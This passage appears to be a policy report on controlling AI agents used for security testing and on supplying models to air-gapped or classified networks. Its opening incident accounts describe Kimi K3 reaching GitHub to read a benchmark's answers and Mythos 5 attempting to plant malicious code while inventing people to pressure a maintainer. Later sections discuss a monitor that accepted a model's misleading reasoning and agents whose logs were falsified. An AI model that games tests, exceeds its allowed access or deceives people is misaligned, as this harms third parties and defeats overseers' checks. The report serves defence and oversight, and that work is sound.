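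Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out through a smaller gap in its network restrictions. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier Security, an American company, ran the test independently using Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software, although some headlines placed the incident in a test environment belonging to the institute. Frontier had blocked most of the web but left a few sites open for installing and updating software, including GitHub, where developers publish code. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's own files and read the answers.

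The two organisations disagreed about who was at fault. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the sandbox had leaked, but also that Kimi K3 lacked the internal guardrails of other models. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure Inspect themselves (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). The institute has the better case on configuration, since Frontier controlled the settings and had not meant to allow internet access. Singer's comparison with other models also looks weak. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 did not try to exploit any outside system, whereas Claude models with accidental internet access attacked several.

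A list of permitted websites can give an AI access to far more than a tester intended. GitHub and PyPI both host material uploaded by millions of people, so allowing either one lets in much more than the few packages needed. A deployer can instead copy those packages to a server inside the laboratory and block the original sites.

UK AISI's own incident resulted from its decision to give agents open internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute wanted the agents to be able to download tools and the test to resemble a real attack. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer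 refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

The institute had judged this level of access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The agents stayed inside the virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, but none tried to break out. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges.

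In all three cases the agents used a route that someone had left open, so the incidents do not show how well a working barrier would hold. OpenAI's containment tests of Astra are a reminder that such barriers can break. A deployer should use two barriers of different kinds, so that one flaw does not open both. Where the work allows it, having no physical network connection is better still.

Whatever the design, someone has to test it from the agent's position. Before a session, a person can log in to the agent's machine with the agent's permissions and try to reach a list of forbidden destinations. Every attempt should fail. The test takes a few minutes and should also follow each change to the network, because maintenance can open an unintended route. This test would very likely have exposed the openings in the Anthropic and Kimi K3 cases.

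### A second person for irreversible actions

An agent can do damage without leaving its permitted scope. If it has legitimate access to a server, it can delete files or crash the server, and a firewall will let the commands through. A second person should have to approve any action that is hard to undo before the gateway passes it on. Such actions include deleting or overwriting data, changing passwords, running an exploit that might crash a working system, and adding a target to the authorisation.

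The approver can't review every command. An agent may issue a thousand in a session, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. People asked to approve hundreds of harmless steps also tend to stop reading them. The deployer should therefore let the agent scan and read freely within the permitted scope and require approval only for a few serious decisions.

The approval screen should show the exact command, the target, the likely effect and how to reverse it. It should keep the model's own explanation separate, because that explanation could mislead a tired approver. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

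The approval also has to come from a real second person. Since Mythos 5 invented colleagues to support its request, a chat message or an email is not enough. The approver should sign in with a physical security key on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. The gateway should reject an approval from whoever started the session. That rule also stops a dishonest tester from approving an attack alone.

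### A hospital test

Suppose a hospital asks its ten-person security team to test whether an intruder could move from an office computer to more important systems. The team has a lead, six testers, two approvers who do not run sessions, and one administrator who looks after the gateway and the model's server. They work in a laboratory with no internet connection and use an open-weight model whose hash the administrator has checked.

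The laboratory contains copies of 30 hospital systems, with invented patients and new passwords. A single cable connects it to the live hospital network through a firewall. The hospital's network department, which is separate from the security team, controls the firewall and keeps the cable unplugged except during agreed hours. While the cable is plugged in, the laboratory is not air-gapped, and the security team applies stricter rules.

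The hospital's chief executive signs a two-week authorisation. It lists the ten people, the 30 copies and 24 live addresses of office computers and internal web servers. It excludes everything else, including systems that suppliers run for the hospital, because the hospital cannot give permission on a supplier's behalf.

| | Laboratory copies | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 30 copied systems | 24 listed addresses |
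| Hours | Any time in the two weeks | Three nights, 22:00 to 04:00 |
| Permitted tools | Scanner, command line, exploit tools | Slow scanner and version checker; others only after approval |
| Agent may do alone | Scan, exploit and change the copies | Scan and read software versions |
| Second person must approve | Wiping a copy that other testers are using | Any exploit, login or change |
| Denied routes | Internet, live network, gateway controls, other sessions | Internet, wards, medical devices, patient records, backups, suppliers' systems, gateway controls, other sessions |

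Most of the hacking takes place on the copies. A tester signs in, selects the authorisation and starts a session, and the gateway issues credentials that expire after eight hours. Over two days the agent finds a flaw in a copied web server, takes over the server and reaches the copied staff directory. It also finds an administrator's password, which works only inside the laboratory, so a mistake with it can do little harm.

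The team then needs to know whether the live web server has the same flaw. Before the first night, the administrator confirms from the agent's machine that the 24 addresses respond and that a sample of forbidden ones do not. The agent checks the software version, and it matches. That would be enough for many hospitals to order the repair, and the team could stop there.

If the hospital wants proof, the agent has to run the exploit on the live server. The firewall controls traffic leaving the laboratory, but the web server is on the other side of it and may have its own connections to the wards or the internet, which an agent that took over the server could use. The network department therefore blocks the server's other connections for the night, and a member of the hospital's staff stands by to restore it from a backup. One of the approvers waits until both precautions are in place before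 reviewing the exact command and allowing it.

The same night, the agent tries to connect to a file server that is not on the list, and the gateway blocks the connection. The tester thinks the server is important, and may well be right, but neither the tester nor the approvers can add it. The lead has to ask the chief executive to sign a change, and the network department has to open the route. The team will probably lose a night's work, but the delay also lets the hospital check what the server does before anyone attacks it.

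The arrangement also limits what the administrator could do alone. The administrator could start the model without the gateway, bypassing its filters and permissions and the approver. But the network department's firewall would still block everything except the 24 addresses, and the cable would be disconnected outside the agreed hours. To attack the wards from the laboratory, the administrator would need help from the network department, a flaw in the firewall, or control of one of the 24 live machines and its connections. The hospital can make this last route harder by restricting the outgoing connections of all 24 machines while the cable is in.

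None of these limits stops a member of the team from reading an exploit, remembering it and using it elsewhere. With an open-weight model the added danger is modest, since the same person could have used a copy at home. The danger is greater when the exploit depends on details of the hospital's systems, which a copy at home would not have.

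## Recording, reviewing and stopping use on site

The hospital's firewall would not detect a tester who spent an evening building an attack on another organisation's software, because that work can stay inside the laboratory. If the system ran on the provider's servers, the provider might find the session by searching its records. When the system runs on site, the hospital has to keep the records itself, have someone read them, and be able to shut the system down if that person finds misuse.

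### What to record

The gateway should log every prompt and output, including any reasoning the model writes. It should also log each tool call with its exact arguments and result, each permission check (whether or not the action went ahead), and each approval. Every entry needs a time, a named person, an authorisation number, and the versions of the model, filter and tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds uses of credentials, changes to the agent's memory and network requests to this list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions, which would help a reviewer trace a bad action to a planted file.

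An approval record is little use unless it shows what the person approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The click doesn't prove that anyone authorised that recipient and that attachment. The hospital's approval record should therefore contain the exact command and target, along with the approver's digital signature.

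With such records, an auditor can check a claim like "a second person approved every exploit on the live network". One exploit without a matching approval disproves the claim if the approval log is complete. To confirm it, the auditor must match every exploit with an approval and have evidence that no exploit is missing from the records. If the hospital has lost one night's approval log, nobody can settle the claim for that night, and Zhao advises reporting the loss as a separate failure.

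Full records of what the AI does take little storage space. A run of 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set on its cyber ranges, comes to roughly 400 megabytes of text, so 10,000 such runs would take up about four terabytes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read one run, although much of the text may be repetition, because agents reread their earlier work.

### Protecting the log

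Most agents keep their logs in an ordinary file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Logs also lose entries by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that two programs writing to one log at once silently lost about 10% of the records, and eight lost about 31%. The hospital should send all entries through one server that numbers them, then test it by sending a known number of entries from six sessions at once.

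A hash chain makes later changes visible. The log server computes a hash for each entry from its contents, its number and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ)

Altering an entry in a hash-chained log changes that entry's hash and every hash after it. The log server's administrator could still rewrite the whole chain, so *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends storing the latest hash outside the system. In a sealed laboratory, someone can print that hash each evening and give it to another department.

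The hash chain protects log entries only after the software has written them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one agent's software falsify its own log as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

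Comparing an agent's log with a second log kept outside its software exposed altered records much better than careful reading did. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, one AI reviewer detected 49% of the alterations by reading. Another detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37%. In one set of runs, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 untouched records.

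The hospital already has a second log, from the firewall that the network department runs. Each night, software can compare the firewall's connections with the gateway's tool calls. A connection with no matching tool call suggests that someone bypassed the gateway. An administrator who ran the model without the gateway and never touched the live network would appear in neither log. But a power meter on the model's server, read by the network department, might show hours of heavy use that match no logged session.

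Someone outside the security team should read the logs, for instance a technically trained internal auditor who reports to the hospital's chief executive. This reviewer should be able to open the logs but not change them, run the model or approve its actions. A small hospital without such a person could share a reviewer with another hospital.

### Classifiers that run offline

The reviewer needs software to pick out the sessions worth opening. It can flag sessions with refused prompts, but this is unreliable because a model may not refuse harmful requests. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI set it.

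Some open-weight classifiers can run entirely on the hospital's machines. One is Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026. It fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. The deployer writes a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, and the classifier returns a score from 0 to 1. The deployer can change the policy by rewriting the question, without retraining the classifier.

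OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy, but it reasons before answering, which requires more computing. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) therefore describes using smaller, faster classifiers to choose what the model examines. The hospital could run Shieldstral on everything and gpt-oss-safeguard on whatever Shieldstral flags.

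Developers usually publish a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an average of 84.9% on text for both Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. In the cybercrime category, they scored 95.4% and 98.0% respectively. But that test measures whether a classifier can tell one harm from a similar one, such as hacking from malware, not whether it can tell an authorised tester from a criminal.

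The scores also depend heavily on the test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports an F1 score of only 38% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, because it missed 75% of the unsafe text. Most of the examples were offensive language, and the researchers had removed the cybercrime prompts, so the result is little guide to how well the model detects hacking. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without adding cybersecurity data, and acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform it.

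*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that an incident responder and an attacker can submit the same exploit, so a filter that reads only text would struggle to tell them apart. A filter for hacking would flag most of what the hospital's testers do. Letting testers state their authorisation in the prompt may not help. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how three chat models from 2024 answered students in a cyber defence competition. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not.

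*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) suggests using authenticated evidence of authorisation instead. The hospital's gateway holds this evidence, and simple rules there can check the person, target and time. The hospital can then use the classifier for a narrower task, such as detecting whether a session is preparing an attack on software the hospital doesn't use.

Long sessions are also hard to check. Mistral trained Shieldstral on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within that length. A full 100-million-token run would therefore need more than 3,000 checks, none of which would cover the whole session.

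*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that monitors do better when they judge what the agent does instead of the text it receives. Each monitor's score was how often it ranked a harmful run above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. On prompt injection, monitors that judged actions scored 0.99 and those that judged text scored 0.52. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm at the right moment when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. The hospital should therefore use classifiers mainly to find sessions for review, and rely on the gateway and firewall to block actions.

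### How many alarms to expect

Suppose the hospital runs its testing programme for a year, with six testers each starting about seven sessions every working day. That makes roughly 10,000 sessions. Suppose also that 5 of those are abusive, and that the filter catches 95% of abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

- True alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, or about 5
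- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95, or about 100

Only about one alarm in 21 would be real, but the reviewer would get just two alarms a week. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 52 hours a year, which a part-time reviewer could manage.

The same filter would have an F1 score of about 97% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, but about 9% at the hospital. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it depends on how common misuse is. A buyer should instead ask for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

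A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic for everyday text. On harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, Meta's open classifier, and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Specialist work can trigger far more false alarms. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from the biology software company LatchBio, reports that Llama Guard 4 refused 22 of 40 legitimate biology tasks and gpt-oss-safeguard refused 11. If Llama Guard 4 refused legitimate security work at the same rate as biology, the hospital would get about 5,500 false alarms a year.

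Published rates also usually apply to one prompt or answer, not to a whole session. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of commands and its errors are independent, almost every session of 1,000 commands will set off a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of sessions, it could wrongly flag only about one command in 100,000. The hospital would do better to combine the scores for a whole session before alerting anyone.

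The reviewer should also read some sessions at random. This would show the reviewer what normal work looks like, and testers would know that someone might read any session. It is a poor way to catch misuse, because a sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of including one of the five abusive sessions.

### Updates behind an air gap

A sealed laboratory keeps its old classifier until somebody carries in a replacement. Its tests also become outdated, because the saved examples won't include new ways of misusing the model.

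A fixed filter on site does have one advantage for a lawful team: the deployer chooses when to change it. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an authorised testing project in which a tool began refusing work it had done the week before, because the provider had changed its safety classifier.

Updates have to arrive on physical media, which can also carry malware. One person should download the update on a connected machine, check the developer's signature, and write it to a new write-once disc. A second person should scan the disc on a separate machine and compare its hash with one received by another route, such as on a printed sheet. The administrator can then run the old and new filters on the same saved sessions and see where their alarms differ. The old version should stay available in case the new one fails.

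Discs taken into a site should stay there, because they could carry secrets out. A monthly delivery would suit most sites, with a faster procedure for urgent fixes. Each delivery can also include software patches and new examples of misuse for the tests.

### Stopping the system

An agent that issues 1,000 commands in an eight-hour session runs one about every 29 seconds, so a ten-minute delay in stopping it allows about 20 more. When an agent is doing damage, anyone on the team should be able to start the following procedure without asking permission.

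1. **Cut the network.** The network department unplugs the cable between the laboratory and the live network. If the agent has taken over a live machine, the department isolates that machine as well.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The gateway cancels every session's credentials and suspends the accounts of the people involved. System owners change any passwords the agent found.
3. **Freeze the agents.** The administrator suspends their virtual machines and leaves them in that state, because switching them off would erase evidence in memory. The team then looks for programs the agent left running elsewhere, which can continue after the model stops.
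4. **Preserve the evidence.** The outside reviewer copies the logs, saved memory and settings to write-once discs and records their hashes. The reviewer also compares the log's hash chain with the last printed hash.
5. **Account for the weights.** The reviewer checks file-access records, backups and removable drives for copies.

If the hospital fine-tuned the missing copy on its own records, it should treat those records as exposed, because the copy could reveal some of them. If the model is closed, the hospital has to tell the supplier. If the administrator is a suspect, the network department and the reviewer should take over the administrator's steps.

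The hospital should also tell the owner of any outside system the agent reached. The chief executive should allow a restart only after the reviewer has explained what happened and the team has tested the repair. Staff who have never practised the procedure probably won't know which cable to disconnect during an incident.

### When to test again

| Event | What to test before work continues |
|---|---|
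| New, fine-tuned or compressed model | Hacking ability, refusals, and the filter's catch and false-alarm rates |
| New tool, scaffolding or permission | Hacking ability with the change, scope checks, and whether every action reaches the log |
| New classifier or policy question | Saved legitimate sessions and planted examples of misuse |
| Change to the firewall or cabling | Forbidden destinations, tried from the agent's machine |
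| Every month, even without changes | Forbidden destinations, agreement between the logs, and new examples of misuse |
| Every six months | A timed practice of the stop procedure |

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the team plants 20 abusive sessions and the filter catches 19, the measured catch rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. Public test sets can supply more cases. *CyberDualEval* (2026), for example, contains 430 tasks, each with separate stages for explaining a flaw, demonstrating it and exploiting it.

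The team also has to agree on which examples count as misuse. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three experts discussed 300 candidate requests and kept only the 150 they all agreed on. The hospital should have at least two people label its own examples, and it should keep the disputed ones to see how the filter treats borderline work.

### Privacy and secrecy

A complete log is dangerous to keep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it may contain personal data and access credentials, which make it a valuable target. The hospital's log would also contain working attacks on the hospital. Staff may also object to their employer recording everything they type.

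These are good reasons to restrict access to the log, but not to do without one. The hospital can encrypt the log's contents and let the reviewer open only sessions that raise an alarm or fall in the random sample. It should tell testers what it records, and not use the log to judge their ordinary performance. It can also delete old contents without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a design in which the operator erases the encrypted text after a set period but keeps its hash and a record of each decision.

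Secrecy is a harder objection on a defence or intelligence network, where even the list of targets may be classified. One answer is to use inspectors with the necessary security clearance. They can read the full log on site, question staff, repeat some of the tests, and take out only a report that the deployer has checked for secrets. The deployer should be able to remove classified details from the report but not change its conclusions.

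Inspectors who can't enter could receive a restricted summary instead. It might include the number of sessions, alarms and confirmed cases of misuse, any gaps in the log, and the hashes of the model and the latest log entry. If exact counts would reveal how busy the unit is, the deployer can give ranges.

Cryptography lets an outsider check parts of such a summary. If the log server arranges its hashes in a tree, it can prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design whose proof takes only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts each entry so that the operator can disclose entries one at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that every event reached the log.

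The inspector should choose which log entries to check, because a sample the deployer picked would prove very little. The inspector should also compare those entries with a log that someone other than the deployer keeps. If 1% of the actions on a live network lacked approval, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unapproved action.

Cleared inspectors can examine much more than a summary would contain, but they may work for the same ministry as the people they inspect. A separate body, such as a national audit office or a parliamentary committee with cleared staff, would be more independent. In a sovereign deployment, the state can still refuse that body access, and no outside company can overrule that refusal.

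## Supplying closed models to classified and sovereign networks

Unlike the developer of an open model, a company that supplies a closed model to a sealed network is the only holder of the weights, so it can encrypt them and choose which machines receive the key. The customer controls everything else, including the building, power supply, computer and staff.

### Running weights that the owner cannot read

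Protecting the weights in storage is easy, because the customer learns nothing from copying an encrypted file. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model at a useful speed, and the administrator of an ordinary computer can read whatever is in its memory.

Confidential computing sets aside a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the area's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so the operating system and its administrators can read only scrambled data. Most of a model's arithmetic runs on separate AI chips, which need the same protection. NVIDIA builds this protection into its Blackwell chips, which Google uses to run its closed model, Gemini, on customers' premises.

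Before the supplier hands over the decryption key, it has to know what will receive it. Attestation provides the evidence. As the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software inside. It joins that hash to a random number that the supplier has just sent, and signs the two with a private key that only a genuine chip has. The supplier then releases the decryption key only if

the signature is genuine, h = h\*, n = n\*, and t < T

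Here h is the reported hash and h\* is the hash of the approved software, n is the random number in the report and n\* is the one the supplier sent, and t is today's date and T is the date the licence expires. Checking the random number stops the customer from reusing a report from before it changed the software.

The protected area also creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in its report. The supplier encrypts the weights' decryption key with this public key, so only the protected area can recover it. The area then decrypts the weights and starts answering prompts. A licence signed by the supplier specifies which machine the software may run on, which model version it may run, and when the licence expires. The customer cannot edit the licence without invalidating the signature, or remove the licence check without changing the software's hash.

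The approved software can include the supplier's classifiers. An administrator who deletes them changes the software's hash, and the machine gets no key the next time it starts. This would give the supplier a filter that the machine's own administrators could not switch off, which ordinary local controls cannot provide. It would still have the other weaknesses of local filters.

Confidential computing also protects the customer. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes using it to protect both the model's weights and the customer's prompts. A ministry can therefore run the model on one machine without revealing its secrets to Google or gaining access to the weights.

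### What an air gap takes away

With a live connection, the supplier can demand a new attestation every hour and refuse the key to a machine that fails. Behind an air gap, the supplier could send someone with the key each time the machine starts, but a defence ministry won't want to wait for that person after every power cut. The supplier could instead install a key server on site in a tamper-resistant box, or the chip could store the key in a form that only that chip, running the same software, can decrypt. Both arrangements let the machine restart without outside help, but the supplier has to consent in advance and can't withdraw that consent remotely.

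The supplier can't quickly warn the site about a compromised chip either. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, the manufacturer can add that chip to its list of revoked chips, but a sealed site will keep trusting it until someone carries in the new list and the owner agrees to load it.

Expiry dates are also hard to enforce, because the owner of a sealed machine can set its clock back. The software can instead count hours of operation with a tamper-resistant counter that only goes up, but this limits total use rather than calendar time. If a supplier allows 2,160 hours (90 × 24) for a 90-day licence, a site that runs the model eight hours a day can use it for 270 days. A battery-powered clock inside a sealed module would come closer to enforcing a real date, but a flat battery could stop the model.

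The owner can also open the server's case and attack the hardware directly. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server chips that needs less than $1,000 of equipment. They recovered keys that let them forge Intel attestation reports and made an Nvidia AI chip appear protected when it was not. Intel and AMD do not claim that the technology stops physical attacks of this kind.

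A government laboratory would have far more money and time than these researchers, so a supplier shouldn't count on confidential computing to stop a state that has decided to take the weights. Against such a state, the supplier has only its contract and its control over future versions. Confidential computing is still good protection against a dishonest administrator or a thief who copies the disks.

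### Gemini on a customer's own server

In 2025 Gemini became the first proprietary frontier model offered for use on customers' premises, including air-gapped sites, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Google Cloud says its equipment ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks.

*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* quotes a representative of one of the server's suppliers, who said that if someone tampers with the machine, it turns off, loses the model and records a marker of the violation. The customer then has to send it back. This is a sensible way to protect the weights, but a defence ministry might worry about losing its model at a bad moment, for instance if a technician triggered the shutdown during a repair, and would want a spare machine.

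The server also has to reconnect briefly, through a private channel, to receive a new version of Gemini, and it isn't air-gapped during that time. A site that forbids all outside connections would have to keep its old version or find another way to replace it.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants to build more of this control into the chips. The paper discusses FlexHEG, a proposed kind of chip-level attestation, along with chips that would log training runs, stop working outside a permitted country or prevent more than one copy of a model from running. Older chips lack these features, which is a serious problem for controlling open weights but matters less for a closed model, because the supplier can insist on new hardware. But a state would have to accept controls designed by a chipmaker, probably a foreign one, inside a network it had sealed off to avoid outside control. And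 unless the new chips were much harder to attack physically, the state could still defeat those controls.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI avoided most of these problems by keeping the model in the cloud. In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

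OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model and can update its classifiers. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", although the published terms do not specify what they can see or stop. OpenAI will not supply models that lack safety training or put its models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard drones).

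The contract's wording is looser than the red lines. It permits all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department can change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published text gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but not for its general reference to Department policy.

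On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Because the amendment covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, it is debatable whether the ban applies to information on Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

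OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, so a cloud-only agreement rules them out. The argument is a good one when the weapon is a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam. But a weapon with a dependable link could take instructions from a model in a data centre, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its classifiers and staff to notice this use. OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks it.

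None of the red lines mentions hacking. A lawful cyber operation against a foreign network would fall within the permitted purposes, and only OpenAI's safeguards could stop the model from helping with it.

OpenAI gave up much more control when it supplied Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy. In 2025 it transferred the weights of its o3 model to the laboratory for use on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. OpenAI had said it would review uses selectively and that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. But with the weights on the laboratory's own machine, OpenAI can't replace a classifier overnight or close a user's account, as it can in its own cloud.

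Los Alamos has armed guards, cleared staff and decades of experience keeping secrets, so transferring OpenAI's model there probably added little risk of theft by outsiders. OpenAI mainly lost the chance to notice misuse by authorized users.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic also had little control over the models it supplied to the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic told the court about these models. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not read the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic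 could not see the scores. To change a model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies tested before approving it.

Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded a contract that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

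On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

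A Department memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this, and the government stopped relying on the claim. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", and that the software might contain restrictions the government did not know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not change its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess military decisions.

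On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252, the law at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin held that it covers secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The day after the designation, the Department's negotiator wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but she accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

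Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation has a broader definition, which refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

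Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the other verbs in the definition do. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes Henderson's warning that, under the majority's reading, contractors become a risk if they are willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

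The two courts' readings of the law are compatible because the laws are worded differently. The appeals court accepted that the California court had reasonably found no hostile motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But Lin found that the Department had acted in retaliation, while the appeals court found that it had acted because of a dispute over a contract term.

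The two courts also gave the same events different weight. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. In another incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The appeals court described a dispute over whether the contract allowed that use, while the California court noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop it and had told the Department that it did not object.

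On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a court decides otherwise, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

### What the ruling means for other suppliers

The appeals ruling applies to refusal training, which still works behind an air gap. Anthropic had no remote control over Claude Gov, so the court relied on how the company had trained the model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court also relied on the possibility of future updates. The same reasoning could apply to many suppliers. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

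OpenAI has much more technical control over its deployment than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, yet the Department accepted OpenAI's terms within days of designating Anthropic.

| | OpenAI's cloud agreement | Claude Gov | Gemini on an air-gapped server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the running model | A cloud service, with safeguards run by OpenAI | The Department or its contractors | The customer, inside a protected area |
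| Can the supplier check prompts? | Yes, with classifiers | No | No |
| Can it change safeguards during use? | Yes | No, it can only offer a new model | Not while the server is disconnected |
| Can it stop the model? | It can end the contract | No | Not remotely, but tampering shuts the server down |
| Main limits on use | Contract, classifiers and cleared staff | Contract and trained refusals | Trained refusals; encryption prevents copying, not misuse |

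The Department's different treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that it cared less about technical control than about who decides which uses are acceptable. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

### Why states and suppliers disagree

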